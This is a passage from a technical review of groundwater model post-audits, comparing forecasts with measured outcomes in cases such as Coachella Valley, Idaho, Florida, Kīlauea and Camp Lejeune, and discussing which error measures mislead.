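They thought that the model's storage coefficient was probably too low, which made the simulated water table fall too far for a given amount of water released. The model also took almost all of the pumped water from storage in the basin's main aquifer, and probably underestimated the other sources. Suppose, as an invented example, that streams and other sources supply a fifth of the pumped water when the model includes none, and that the true storage coefficient is 25 per cent higher than the model's. The average decline is then 0.8/1.25, or 64 per cent, of the model's prediction for the same pumping. Farmers could pump 50 per cent more than the modeller expected, and the water table would still be slightly above the forecast.

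The 1965 forecast was a fair guide for irrigators who cared only about the depth to water, though partly by luck. It was less useful to people downstream. Alley and Emery found some evidence that pumping had reduced streamflow more than the model predicted, as would be expected if the streams were supplying water that the model attributed to storage. Comparing water levels alone would not have revealed the additional loss of streamflow.

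When the modeller calibrated the model, only the northern part of the basin had a significant decline, so the record contained little information about how the rest would respond to heavy pumping. A larger storage coefficient would not necessarily have fixed the model. Alley and Emery concluded that considerable uncertainty about the basin's basic hydrology greatly limited the reliability of any groundwater model of it.

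### Imported water in the upper Coachella Valley

The Coachella forecast concerned a rise in water levels. Around Palm Springs, in the Californian desert, heads fell by more than 100 feet between 1936 and 1974. In 1973 the local water agencies began letting imported Colorado River water soak into the ground from ponds at the upper end of the valley. The USGS's *Predicted Water-Level and Water-Quality Effects of Artificial Recharge* (1978) presents the computer model Lindsay Swain built to predict the effects.

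Swain adjusted transmissivity and natural recharge until the model matched the heads of 1936, when the aquifer was roughly in balance. He then adjusted the storage coefficients to match the record from 1936 to 1968, and checked the model against the record from 1968 to 1974. Without recharge from imported water, the model predicted a further decline near Palm Springs of 40 feet by 1981, 120 feet by 1991 and 200 feet by 2000. The agencies planned to increase that recharge from about 7,500 acre-feet in 1973 to 61,200 acre-feet a year from 1990. Under that plan, the model predicted that the water level would be only 20 feet below its 1974 level in 1991 and would return to the 1974 level by 2000.

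The agencies diverted 252,000 acre-feet to the ponds in 1985 and 298,000 in 1986, four to five times the planned maximum, and the water table near the ponds rose by 300 to 400 feet between 1985 and 1987. Neither published scenario covers those conditions, so comparing the predicted water levels with those measured in the wells would be a poor test of the model.

Konikow and Swain published a post-audit of the model in 1990, which Konikow and Bredehoeft cited two years later. In a separate study, *Evaluation of a Ground-Water Flow and Transport Model* (1992), Reichard and Meadows did something close to the rerun described earlier for separating model error from input error. They moved Swain's model to a newer code, confirmed that it reproduced his earlier results, and ran it for 1979–86 with estimates of the actual pumping and recharge. They made one change to the model at the outset, replacing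 Swain's constant head at the southeastern boundary with the measured decline, because water levels in wells there were falling by one to three feet a year.

Up to 1984, most simulated water levels were reasonably close to the measured ones. Measured levels in three wells were higher than simulated throughout the period, which the auditors attributed to wetter years and more natural recharge than the earlier studies had assumed. In 1985 and 1986, when the large deliveries arrived, the simulated rise near the ponds was much too large.

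Reichard and Meadows tested the possible causes one at a time. They first made the model's aquifer 350 feet thicker around the ponds, because the rising water had saturated more ground and increased the transmissivity, but the simulated rise was still much too large. They then reduced the recharge and found that they had to cap it at 150,000 acre-feet a year to match the water levels in the wells. That cap would leave 60,000 to 100,000 acre-feet a year unaccounted for, which they thought unlikely because the agencies gauged the deliveries and local officials reported that no water had run past the ponds.

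That left the storage coefficient, which Swain had set at 0.02 near the ponds. Raising it to between 0.10 and 0.15 produced a much better match. If a foot of water soaks in and none flows away, the head rises 50 feet with a coefficient of 0.02, but only seven to ten feet with the higher values. According to Reichard and Meadows, the aquifer near the ponds had earlier behaved as if it were partly confined, so a small amount of water changed its head a great deal. In 1985 and 1986, the water rose into as much as 400 feet of previously unsaturated sediment and had to fill the pores there.

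The lower value fits the years from 1979 to 1984 slightly better than the higher one does. It suited the conditions in which Swain had measurements but not those that the recharge programme created. His split-sample test against 1968–74 could not have exposed the problem, because the agencies recharged almost nothing in those years. The auditors chose the higher value after seeing the data, which weakens the case for it. They pointed out that the agencies stopped recharging in 1987, so somebody with the pumping records could test whether the revised model reproduced the decline that followed.

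Swain had also predicted how far the imported water would spread. It contained about three times as much dissolved salt as the native groundwater, and he expected the edge of the salty plume to be 1.1 miles from the ponds by 1981 and 3.1 miles by 1991. He had no series of water-quality measurements for calibrating this part of the model. In the rerun for 1979–86, the simulated salt travelled much more slowly than the actual salt in the valley.

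The measurements suggested that the model erred because it mixed the imported water through the whole thickness of the aquifer. At one site near the ponds, three wells drew water from different depths in the same drill hole, and only the shallowest became saltier in response to the recharge. When Reichard and Meadows confined the flow to the top 20 per cent of the aquifer, the results for several wells improved, although salt still reached the shallowest of the more distant wells earlier than in the simulation.

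For this run, they divided the thickness by five and multiplied the conductivity by five. This left the transmissivity, and therefore the heads, unchanged, but made the water move five times as fast, so nobody could have found the fault from heads. The reviewers of the New Mexico repository made the same complaint about models calibrated on heads, and here the consequence appeared in wells that people were using. An error in this direction is also worse for a water supplier than the opposite error, because the salt arrives earlier than predicted.

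### The waste plume in Idaho

From 1952 the federal nuclear laboratory in eastern Idaho put liquid waste into wells and ponds above the Snake River Plain aquifer, which consists mostly of fractured basalt. In the USGS's *Digital modeling of radioactive and chemical waste transport* (1974), Robertson predicted that chloride and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, might travel up to 15 miles from the discharge points by 2000, while strontium-90 would move only two or three miles. He also predicted that the chloride and tritium plumes would be at or near the laboratory's southern boundary in 1980.

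*Evaluation of a Predictive Ground-Water Solute-Transport Model* (Lewis and Goldstein, 1982) describes the model and the check. One part of the model calculated the flow of water, and the other used that flow to simulate how the waste moved and spread and how the tritium decayed. Robertson calibrated the spreading by comparing simulated chloride plumes with those mapped for 1958 and 1969. Since he could not know how much waste the laboratory would discharge after 1973, or how much water would soak in from the Big Lost River, he ran several scenarios. In one, disposal stopped in 1973 and the river supplied no water. In another, disposal continued at the 1973 rate and the river recharged the aquifer every other year.

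In the summer of 1980 the laboratory paid for eight new wells near the southern boundary, where the plumes were predicted to be arriving. Only two contained detectable waste, and both were two to three miles short of the boundary. The fronts of the plumes lay one to three miles behind their simulated positions. The central parts were close to the simulations, but the chloride had spread further sideways than predicted, and a long lobe predicted to extend towards the boundary was missing.

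Lewis and Goldstein judged the simulations "approximately correct" and considered the differences in detail to be expected. Whether that is fair depends on whether the error is compared with the total distance tritium had travelled or only with its advance after the modelling. Tritium had travelled about 7.6 miles since disposal began, and its front was about two miles short of the prediction, so the predicted distance was roughly a quarter too long. But tritium had already covered most of that distance when Robertson calibrated the model. At its apparent rate of four to five feet a day, it would have advanced about two miles in the seven years between the modelling and the check, so the error was about as large as the entire advance expected over the forecast period.

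The auditors gave several explanations, including that the modeller had deliberately leaned towards the worst case and that actual disposal and recharge had differed from the assumptions. The river had flowed strongly for three years after 1973, then supplied little or no recharge from 1977 to 1980. The laboratory had meanwhile increased its chloride discharge. Neither scenario matched this history, though the one with continued disposal came closer for chloride.

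The worst-case argument is only partly convincing. The tritium simulation that Lewis and Goldstein used for comparison optimistically assumed that disposal had stopped in 1973, but its front was still too far south.

They also listed possible faults in the model itself. The grid was coarse, with points 4,200 feet apart. The model had no vertical flow, although the waste water was slightly denser than the groundwater and might sink. The transmissivity and porosity might be wrong, and a porosity of 12 per cent instead of the assumed 10 would slow the water by about 17 per cent. Chloride might also diffuse from the fractures into the pores of the solid basalt, which would hold it back. A zone of less permeable volcanic rock near the boundary might be obstructing the flow and turning it sideways.

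One of the calibrated values is consistent with this last suspicion. Robertson got his best match with a mixing length of 300 feet along the direction of flow and 450 feet across it. Plumes usually spread more along the flow than across it, and the Coachella model used 100 feet along the flow and 33 feet across it. Robertson's large sideways value may have made up for a diversion of the flow that the model did not contain. The National Academies committee later warned that calibrated parameters can compensate for omissions in this way, but the audit did not test whether that happened here.

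The measured plume is uncertain too. Lewis and Goldstein noted that there might be too few wells to map it accurately and that some of the new wells might be too shallow to detect waste that had sunk. In one of the two wells where tritium was detected, a pumping test gave a transmissivity of about 50 square feet a day, compared with 134,000 or more for the aquifer in general, perhaps because the well ended in the dense middle of a lava flow. If some of the waste passed beneath the wells, part of the apparent error in the prediction comes from inaccurate mapping of the plume.

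Lewis and Goldstein left the recalibration for later work and did not rerun the model with the actual disposal and river flow, so they listed possible causes of the error without estimating how much each contributed. For people living beyond the boundary, the forecast erred on the safe side, because the waste did not reach the boundary as early as predicted.

### Salt in the Arkansas River valley

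Konikow and Bredehoeft, the two leading critics of 1992, had themselves made a prediction that failed. In the early 1970s they modelled an 11-mile reach of the Arkansas River valley in southeastern Colorado, where farmers irrigate with river water and groundwater. Part of the water evaporates and leaves its salt behind, so they used the model to study whether the groundwater would become steadily saltier. They calibrated the model in 1973 on detailed measurements from 1971 and 1972. It predicted that salinity would rise by about 2 to 3 per cent a year if irrigation continued as before. Compounded over ten years, that is an increase of 22 to 34 per cent.

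Konikow and Person sampled the area again in the winter of 1982. In *Assessment of long-term salinity changes in an irrigated stream-aquifer system* (1985), they reported no significant net change in salinity since the winter of 1972, but a significant increase between the winters of 1971 and 1972, the calibration period. A few older measurements, going back to 1895, also supported the idea that salinity had long been in balance with irrigation, fluctuating without a lasting trend.

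Their explanation was that the river had happened to become saltier during the calibration year, as had the water in the leaky canals and on the fields. The model was therefore calibrated as if a short-lived rise were normal. Konikow and Person wrote that the predictions of a long-term increase "were invalid", probably for this reason. This is close to the admission of failure that Oreskes and colleagues said they had never seen in print, although it concerns the predictions and not the model itself.

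In a second paper, *Recalibration and predictive reliability of a solute-transport model*, Person and Konikow (1986) tried to repair the model by adding the movement of salt through the unsaturated soil above the water table and re-examining the formula that converted the electrical conductance of water samples into salinity. They then simulated 1971 to 1982 again. When they repeated the 1971–72 river data for every year, the simulated average salinity for 1982 was about 10 per cent too low. When they used the river salinity measured over the whole period, it was within 3 per cent.

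The better river data clearly helped. But the original model had predicted too much salt, and the revised one, when still run with river data from the calibration year, predicted too little. This suggests that the added soil process and the new conversion also had a substantial effect, and that the unusual year did not explain all of the error. The 3 per cent figure does not show how well the model can predict, because the authors revised the model knowing that its earlier prediction for 1982 had failed, and a real forecaster would not have had the river's future salinity.

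The revised model's water levels for 1971–82 agreed well with the observed ones, so Person and Konikow concluded that the original year of data was enough to calibrate the flow. But their statistical analysis of the river indicated that modellers would need at least four years of sampling to calibrate the salt, so the same model could be adequately calibrated for flow and badly calibrated for salt.

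### The five cases side by side

The table gives the time from the forecast, or from the end of calibration, to the check. The errors are those of the forecast, except for Coachella, where they come from a rerun of the model with estimates of the actual pumping and recharge.

| Case | Horizon | Error | Cause stated by the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Arizona | 10 years, 1965–74 | Declines too large by 73 ft on average in 77 wells; standard deviation 47 ft | Too much assumed pumping for the bias; perhaps the two-dimensional model and the neglect of subsidence for the scatter |
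| Blue River, Nebraska | 17 years, 1965–82 | Declines somewhat too large although the assumed pumping was too low | Storage coefficient too low; other sources of water, probably including streams, underestimated |
| Upper Coachella Valley, California | 12 years, 1974–86 | Rise near the ponds much too large in 1985–86; salt too slow | Storage coefficient too low for newly saturated ground; imported water moving mainly through the upper part of the aquifer |
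| Idaho waste plume | 7 years, 1973–80 | Plume fronts 1 to 3 miles too far advanced; central parts close | Cautious assumptions; wrong disposal and recharge; possibly porosity, vertical flow and other properties of the model |
| Arkansas River valley, Colorado | 10 years, 1972–82 | Salinity rise of 2 to 3 per cent a year predicted; no significant net change | Calibration during an unrepresentative rise in the river's salinity |

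In each case the main quantity changed less than the model predicted. Heads in Arizona and Nebraska fell less, the water near the Coachella ponds rose less, the Idaho waste moved less far, and the Colorado groundwater did not become saltier. These results don't justify a general rule, because the salt in Coachella moved faster than predicted and pumping in Nebraska seems to have taken more water from the rivers than predicted.

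Five cases are also very few, and they are not independent of one another. All come from the USGS and concern the western half of the United States, and four cover irrigated or dry valleys with heavily used aquifers. Konikow took part in the audits of three of the models, and by 1992 he was hardly a neutral observer. However, apart from Konikow's work on Arizona, he, Swain and Emery were auditing models they had built and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the models' faults. Anderson and Woessner's 1992 review also covered only five post-audits.

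Some audits had motives other than an interest in failure. The Idaho wells were a response to public concern about the waste and to gaps in the monitoring network, and the Californian water-quality regulator wanted to know whether the existing Coachella model was worth developing further. In every case, somebody had kept the old forecast, had continued measuring, and had the money or curiosity to compare the forecast with the measurements. This could bias the sample in either direction. Auditors are more likely to check a forecast that well measurements have visibly contradicted, but a site with good records also gave its modeller more data than most sites do. It is unknown how many forecasts from the same years went unchecked, or how many of those turned out well.

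## Predictions checked since the dispute

Hydrogeologists have continued to publish post-audits since 1992, but not many. Kidmose, Troldborg and Refsgaard said they carried out theirs, *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions*, because such checks were scarce. Some of the later forecasts were as wrong as the early ones, but several were fairly accurate. The later forecasts cover subjects as different as a volcanic crater lake and a motorway excavation, and the time between forecast and outcome ranges from one week to more than a decade.

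### A worst case that was too mild

Modellers developed a model of a proposed municipal wellfield in Florida in 1978 and revised it in 1981. The wells would draw on the Floridan aquifer, which is semiconfined, meaning that a less permeable layer separates it from the shallow aquifer above but lets some water through. The permit allowed 30 million gallons (about 110,000 m³) a day. The modellers assumed that water levels would settle within a few days of the start of pumping, so they simulated 75 days at the full permitted rate with no recharge. They presented the result as the greatest drawdown the wellfield could cause, and the permitting agency accepted the method.

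*Post audit of a numerical prediction of wellfield drawdown* (Stewart and Langevin, 1999) found that actual drawdown over 12 years was at least twice the predicted worst case. Stewart and Langevin judged the model's transmissivity, storage and leakage values to be reasonable for the wellfield. The main error was the assumption about time. When they added recharge and evapotranspiration to the model, water levels took between hundreds of days and several years to approach a steady state, and then kept falling slowly.

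A simulation of the strip aquifer can make the cautious assumption of no recharge and still greatly underestimate the drawdown because it covers too short a period. With a transmissivity of 500 m²/day and a storage coefficient of 0.1, wells that extract 0.2 m³/day per metre lower the head at the boundary by 0.28 m in 75 days. Stopping the recharge for those 75 days lowers it by another 0.15 m, for a total of 0.43 m. But 12 years of the same pumping with normal recharge produce a drawdown of 1.8 m. The layered Floridan aquifer responds differently, so only the type of mistake carries over to it, not the numbers.

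Stewart and Langevin also reran the model with the pumping rates of 1980–92, and its results came closer to the measurements. If the wells kept to their permit, the actual rates were no higher than the assumed ones, so the improvement presumably came from simulating years of pumping instead of 75 days. Stewart and Langevin still considered the model reasonable for short-term effects near the wells and blamed the errors on how the modellers had applied it. For the agency, a failed worst case is more serious than an inaccurate best estimate, because anyone who believes a figure is the worst possible has no reason to allow for anything beyond it.

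### Where the pumped water came from

In North Dakota, the Sundre aquifer lies beneath the Minot/Lower Souris aquifer. A model predicted that leakage from the upper aquifer would supply 98 to 99 per cent of the water pumped from the Sundre. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* puts the share at 33 per cent. Another 35 to 53 per cent flowed in sideways through the Sundre aquifer, and the remaining 14 to 32 per cent came from storage in the two aquifers or from bedrock. Between 1976 and 1998, the average drawdown in the observation wells exceeded 44 feet.

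The model thus predicted that at most 2 per cent of the pumped water would come from sources other than the aquifer above, while the auditors attributed about two thirds to other sources. A water manager who trusted the model would have watched the upper aquifer for signs of depletion and paid too little attention to the Sundre. Nobody can meter leakage across a whole aquifer, so the auditors' figure of 33 per cent for leakage from above is also an estimate, but it would have to be badly wrong for the original prediction to be right.

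The auditors blamed an inadequate conceptual model. The modellers had represented only part of the hydrologic system, and the artificial boundaries around that part affected the results more than they had expected. The auditors still considered the model good, given the data then available. Both judgements can be right, since the best model possible with those data may still be too inaccurate for planning.

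*Post Audit Analysis of a Groundwater Level Prediction Model* (2013) reports that calibration for the Ravnik pumping site in Croatia gave a very low net infiltration rate when the site began operating, and that the rate then rose slowly. Modellers often hold this rate constant. The rise is plausible in a semiconfined aquifer, because pumping lowers the head below the confining layer and so draws more water down through it. A model calibrated on the first years, with the infiltration rate held constant, would have predicted too large a fall in water levels. In Florida, the assumption that levels would soon settle led to a prediction of too small a fall.

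### Uranium that stayed in the ground

A mill at Naturita, Colorado, processed ore from 1941 to 1974 and left uranium in a shallow aquifer. In *Post Audit of a Field Scale Reactive Transport Model of Uranium*, Curtis (2015) tested a model of the site that he and his colleagues had calibrated on data from 1986 to 2001. The model predicted that the uranium concentration would fall significantly faster from 2002 to 2015 than it did.

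The failure is informative because the modellers had used much more than head measurements. They estimated the aquifer's conductivity from chloride concentrations and the water's age, which they determined from tritium and helium. They used laboratory experiments to model how uranium attaches to mineral grains. The calibrated model reproduced both the tracer data and the uranium, acidity and alkalinity measured at the site. Oreskes and colleagues had argued that many tests of different kinds confirm a model better than a few similar ones. This model matched several kinds of data over 15 years, but its predictions for the next 14 years failed.

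The original model assumed that the uranium on the grains and the uranium in the water were always in equilibrium. If so, clean water entering the aquifer flushes the uranium out fairly steadily. But if some of the uranium sits in pores through which water hardly moves, it seeps out slowly and keeps the concentration high for much longer. Curtis was testing models that included slow release, using experiments on scales from a 20 cm column to a few metres of the field site. In 2015 he presented slow release as a possible but unconfirmed explanation. Whatever the cause, a site manager who relied on the original model would have expected natural processes to clean the aquifer sooner than they did.

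### Predictions for engineering works

Engineers used a groundwater model to design a system to extract, treat and reinject contaminated water at a military ammunition facility. Andersen and Lu (2003), in *A Post Audit of a Model-Designed Ground Water Extraction System*, checked the model's predictions about a year after the system started. Water levels indicated that the wells were containing the contaminated water throughout the required area, but the levels had changed less than predicted, particularly in the deeper parts of the aquifer.

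Andersen and Lu could match the observed changes only by altering the model's hydraulic properties by a factor of two to five. They suggested two reasons for the error. The modellers may have given too little weight to data from the deeper zones, and they may have applied pumping test results to a larger volume of ground than the tests had affected.

Such an error could have spoiled the design. In a simple uniform aquifer, wells that extract Q cubic metres a day capture the water from a strip upstream whose width is

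width = Q / (T × natural slope of the head)

If the wells pump 1,000 m³/day, the transmissivity is 500 m²/day and the slope is 0.002, the wells capture a strip 1,000 m wide. If the transmissivity is really 1,000 m²/day, they lower the head less than expected and capture a strip only 500 m wide, so contaminated water might escape around the sides. Andersen and Lu therefore simulated the capture zones with both the original and the corrected properties. They concluded that the model had helped the design despite its errors. The containment shows that the design worked during its first year, but not that the engineers based it on the right properties.

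The Danish post-audit concerned a motorway at Silkeborg, where contractors had to lower a shallow water table during construction. Kidmose and his colleagues compared three versions of the model:

| Version | Geology | Data used for calibration | Root-mean-square error of heads over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | As understood when engineers designed the motorway | Heads and streamflow | 2.38 m |
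| Geology | Revised after geologists saw the slopes exposed by excavation | Heads and streamflow | 1.79 m |
| Hydrogeology | Same revised geology | Heads and streamflow, plus pumping and drawdown during construction | 2.26 m |

The baseline model had predicted a pumping volume close to what the contractors actually pumped. No one could have inferred this accuracy from the model's head error of more than 2 m. Ranking the revised versions by head error is also misleading. The third version matched the heads less well than the second because its calibration also had to fit the pumping data, which are more relevant to draining an excavation.

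The auditors judged the original range of uncertainty too narrow by comparing it with the ranges from the updated models, not by counting how often outcomes fell outside it.

*Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions* also lists the 95 per cent limits for each calibrated parameter. In one of the three calibrations, the limits for the conductivity of the glacial clay were about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 7 × 10⁸ metres per second, a range so wide that the measurements evidently contained almost no information about the clay. However, the modellers fixed the conductivity of the terrace sand, rather than calibrating it, in the areas where test pumping had been done. If much of the pumped water came from that sand, this may help to explain why the forecast of volume was good.

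At another contaminated site, the first extraction system fell short of expectations, and engineers used a more elaborate numerical model to design additional wells. Auditors found that predicted and actual water levels differed partly because the system pumped less than the designers had assumed.

Mines need similar forecasts of how much water they will have to pump out. In *Audit Of Model Predictions Of Dewatering Requirements*, Moreno, Sinton and Vogwill (2003) compared five-year-old predictions with operating data from a gold mine in a collapsed volcanic crater open to the sea. They examined the reasons for the discrepancies and stressed that such forecasts depend heavily on the conceptual model. They also compared "hot" and "cold" versions of the model, because the ground is geothermally heated and a standard groundwater model ignores the heat. At a mine-water conference, Bekesi (2025)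 listed errors that hydrogeologists commonly found when reviewing models, including numerical models that did not properly represent the conceptual model and the use of calibration or uncertainty analysis in place of field data.

### Water in a volcanic crater

When the lava lake at the summit of Kīlauea, in Hawaii, drained in 2018, scientists worried about explosive eruptions. Their conceptual model was that groundwater would enter the conduit and set off explosions once the lava dropped below the water table. *Modeling groundwater inflow to the new crater lake at Kīlauea Volcano, Hawaiʻi* (Ingebritsen, Flinders and colleagues, 2021) describes a numerical model that contradicted this expectation. In this model, liquid water could not cross the very hot rock around the conduit, so it would probably take months or years to arrive.

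In late spring 2018 the modellers forecast that liquid water would appear after 3 to 24 months and flow in at 10 to 100 kg per second. Water appeared in late July 2019, about 14 months after the summit collapsed, and the lake then filled at about 27 kg per second, both well within the forecast ranges.

The modellers took the permeability of the rock from a nearby research drillhole and the height of the water table from the drillhole and geophysical surveys, and did not calibrate the model. De Marsily had recommended much the same approach for predicting effects that nobody has yet been able to observe. The success shows that a model can usefully forecast an event at a site with no record of such events, provided that someone has measured the relevant properties nearby.

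The ranges were wide, spanning a factor of eight for the dates and a factor of ten for the rates, but they were narrow enough to be useful because they excluded the immediate inflow that scientists had feared. However, the summit kept collapsing for about two months after the forecast and left a crater that extended below the water table, so the water filled a different space from the drained conduit that the modellers had originally considered.

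A second model, built for the crater's new shape, forecast that the lake would keep filling for several years. In *Post audit of simulated groundwater flow to a short-lived (2019-2020) crater lake*, Flinders, Kauahikaua and colleagues (2021) compared predictions with observations until 20 December 2020, when an eruption poured lava into the lake, then 51 m deep, and boiled it away, ending the test early. They concluded that simple models can sometimes work in complex settings. The same four people wrote both papers, so they were judging their own forecast, but anyone can check the dates and filling rates.

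### Choosing the measure of error

The Silkeborg model predicted pumped volumes better than its errors in head would suggest. A model can also predict flow worse than its fit to heads would suggest. At a site where engineers used trenches to recirculate and clean groundwater, hydrogeologists compared a model with measurements at low, middle and high water tables. The head errors were smallest at the middle level, and the correlation between simulated and measured heads was highest at the high level. But the simulated flow lines, which show where the water goes, matched worst at the high level and best at the low level, where the head errors were largest.

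The direction of groundwater flow depends on differences in head between places. If a model puts the head 1 m too high everywhere, the root-mean-square error is 1 m but every flow line is correct. If two wells 100 m apart have measured heads of 5.00 and 4.95 m, a model that gives 4.96 and 4.99 m is wrong by only 4 cm at each well but reverses the direction of flow between them. Someone designing a clean-up should therefore test the flow lines, while the error in head is more useful to the owner of a shallow well.

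The Uley South basin is the main source of municipal water on South Australia's Eyre Peninsula. In the Department for Environment and Water's *Uley South groundwater model* (2024), modellers checked a model calibrated on data from 1961–2017 against water levels from 2018 to 2023. The root-mean-square error was 0.27 m, compared with 0.62 m for the calibration period. They called the performance very good and saw no need to recalibrate.

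The modellers ran the model with the pumping and recharge of 2018–23, so the result excludes input error. They had also calibrated it against an unusually informative record. The USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* describes too short a calibration period as a common finding of post-audits, but the Uley South calibration covered 57 years, a variable climate and extraction between 2 and 7 billion litres a year.

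The error was smaller after 2017, but it was measured at 53 wells rather than the 103 used in the first period, so the decrease does not show that the model had improved. The modellers also reported the later error as 0.88 per cent of the range of the measured levels, a common measure. Together, the error in metres and this percentage imply a range of about 31 m. An error of one metre at every well would therefore be only about 3 per cent, although a metre could matter a great deal in a basin where people worry about falling levels. They also worry about rising salinity, which a comparison of water levels cannot test.

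### A solvent plume in court

A post-audit from Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, shows how much the choice of measure can matter when money depends on the result. A dry cleaner's next to the Tarawa Terrace part of the base had contaminated the groundwater with the solvent PCE. A federal health agency built a model of the contamination for 1951–94. In *Tarawa Terrace Flow and Transport Model Post-Audit*, Jones and Davis (2024) extended the model to 2008, using later rainfall data and the pumping rates of wells installed to clean up the aquifer. They compared the simulated concentrations with samples taken from 1997 on.

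The mean error was 21 micrograms per litre (µg/L), but the mean absolute error, which ignores the sign of each error, was 334 µg/L. Jones and Davis described the errors as "remarkably well balanced" and took this to indicate a good overall fit. Balance shows only that there was little bias on average. The mean absolute error, 16 times as large as the mean error, is a better guide to how far off the model might be at a particular well.

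The errors balanced only when Jones and Davis included the samples for which either the simulated or the measured concentration was zero. On a logarithmic plot, which cannot show zeros, the simulated concentrations tended to be too high.

Seven of the 37 monitoring wells had high errors, which Jones and Davis associated with anomalies in the measurements. At one well the measured concentration rose from 280 to 6,900 µg/L in three months, and no one could expect a regional model to reproduce that. Another of the seven never had more than 5 µg/L, although it stood beside three heavily contaminated wells. Its steady low readings more likely reflect a local feature of the ground that the model lacks than a sampling error, and an auditor should count the error against the model if the question concerns individual wells. The error matters less for the overall shape and movement of the plume, which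 Jones and Davis considered more important.

The agency built the model to reconstruct how contaminated the drinking water had been. The post-audit tested later years, when the source had stopped and the only active wells in the model were for cleaning up the aquifer. Success in those years gives some support to the reconstruction but does not directly test concentrations at the supply wells decades earlier.

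Jones and Davis wrote the post-audit for a law firm in the litigation over the base's water. In April 2025 the government asked the court to exclude some of their opinions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Camp Lejeune Water Litigation* (2025). The Justice Department had hired its own hydrogeologist to criticise the plaintiffs' modelling, according to the Plaintiffs' Leadership Group's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude Certain Opinions* (2025). Both sides therefore had a financial interest in how a court would interpret the errors.

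Leonard Konikow was one of the plaintiffs' experts. The U.S. government's *Memorandum ISO of U.S. Motion to Exclude Plaintiffs Phase I Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that he had sat on panels advising the health agency in 2005 and 2009. In 1992 he had objected to the word "validated", not to the use of models.

### A log that nobody can tidy up afterwards

Most post-audits depend on someone deciding, years later, to retrieve an old forecast. A forecasting system for Texas's Edwards Aquifer, which supplies more than two million people, instead stores each forecast at the time of issue. *Predictors and Orchestrators* (Lekhak, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which predicts the flow of Comal Springs and the water level in a well called J-17 up to 12 weeks ahead. Each record contains the site, the date of issue and the number of weeks ahead. When the measurement arrives, the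 software adds the outcome and the error, then protects the record from overwriting.

The system uses machine learning instead of equations for groundwater flow. It bases its forecasts on patterns in nearly 80 years of data on rainfall, temperature, spring flow and water levels. Agents based on language models fetch the data and write the reports, but ordinary code calculates the forecasts. The agents cannot change a forecast or an archived record.

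The system began regular operation on 3 August 2026. By 24 August it had issued 96 forecasts, of which 12 had reached their target dates. The average percentage error was 4.3 per cent for the springs and 0.19 per cent for the well. Lekhak and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to establish how well the system works in live use. The effective sample is even smaller, because the six forecasts for each site covered only three different weeks. None was made more than three weeks ahead.

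For three of the Comal Springs forecasts, the log also includes the flow in the week before the system issued them. This allows a comparison with a simple rule that next week's flow will equal the latest measured flow. The rule's average error would have been 0.23 m³/s, and the system's was 0.25 m³/s. Three forecasts are too few to show which method is better, but they do show that a small percentage error is weak evidence of skill when the quantity changes slowly.

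The 0.19 per cent error for the well also makes the prediction look better than it was because it is relative to the water's elevation, which is nearly 200 m. The same errors would exceed 5 per cent if the water level were measured from a reference point 190 m higher. The average error in metres, an underestimate of 0.36 m, does not depend on the reference point. A water manager can compare it with the 3 m that separate the second and third drought stages at that well.

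These stages trigger compulsory cuts in pumping. On 3 August the system predicted a minimum flow of 5.86 m³/s at Comal Springs for the following week. The actual minimum was 5.55 m³/s. The error was less than 6 per cent, but the prediction was above the 5.66 m³/s threshold for the second drought stage and the actual flow was below it.

Tests on past data showed the same weakness on a larger scale. One neural network's predictions of the water level at J-17 four weeks ahead accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the measurements, but they missed every week in which the level fell below the fourth stage. Lekhak and colleagues' preferred method did much better, but 9 to 12 weeks ahead it identified only 42 to 54 per cent of those weeks. A model can have an excellent average score because it is accurate in ordinary weeks, yet fail in the rare weeks that matter most to the regulator.

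A log like this removes one doubt about the published record, because nobody can quietly leave out the forecasts that went wrong. Settling the 1992 dispute this way would take a long time, since forecasts for decades ahead take decades to check. The Edwards system also has no input for pumping, so it cannot predict the effect of a new wellfield.

### Short projects and long forecasts

The table lists the later cases with a definite result. The auditors at Uley South and Tarawa Terrace used actual pumping and estimates of actual recharge, which makes the test easier than a true forecast.

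| Case | Time covered by the check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Florida wellfield | 12 years | Drawdown at least twice the "worst case" |
| Sundre aquifer | About 22 years | Leakage supplied 33 per cent of the pumped water, against 98 to 99 per cent predicted |
| Naturita uranium | 14 years | Concentration fell much more slowly than predicted |
| Military facility | About 1 year | Containment achieved; water levels changed less than predicted |
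| Silkeborg motorway | Construction period | Pumped volume close to the prediction |
| Kīlauea crater lake | About 14 months to first water | Date and rate of inflow within the forecast ranges |
| Uley South | About 5 years, rerun | Root-mean-square error of 0.27 m in water levels |
| Tarawa Terrace | 14 years, rerun | Mean error 21 µg/L; mean absolute error 334 µg/L |
| Edwards Aquifer | 1 to 3 weeks | Average error 4.3 per cent for spring flow |

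In all five early cases, the main quantity changed less than the model had predicted. In the later cases, water levels at the military facility and uranium at Naturita also changed less than predicted, but the drawdown in Florida was much larger. A planner therefore cannot correct for the errors by assuming that models always overpredict change.

Most of the forecasts that succeeded covered short periods, while the clearest failures covered 12 years or more. But short engineering projects have other advantages, so the shorter period alone cannot explain their success. Engineers usually investigate the exact site of the work, as they did with test pumping at Silkeborg. They also need less precision, because a clean-up system either contains the pollution or does not, and a generous design can absorb a large model error. If the water does not behave as expected, they can often change the pumping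 rate or add a well. Regional forecasts cover ground that nobody has tested and depend on what many separate users will do.

The Florida wellfield comes closest to isolating the effect of time. The site, the wells and the parameter values stayed the same, and Stewart and Langevin thought the model could reasonably predict the short-term effects of pumping. It failed when the modellers treated the 75-day result as a limit on what would happen over many years. A longer simulation that included the processes that act over years would have avoided much of the error, so the length of the forecast was not an obstacle in itself. The modellers had left these processes out, and a check after the first 75 days would probably not have exposed the omission.

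## Whether wrong conceptual models or wrong inputs caused the errors

A water manager who learns that an old forecast was badly wrong has to find out why before deciding what to do. If farmers pumped less than the modeller assumed, the model may be sound, and better estimates of pumping would make it useful again. If the modeller left out a source of water, the model's good fit to past heads was misleading, and the manager should spend money on drilling and river gauging rather than on forecasts of demand.

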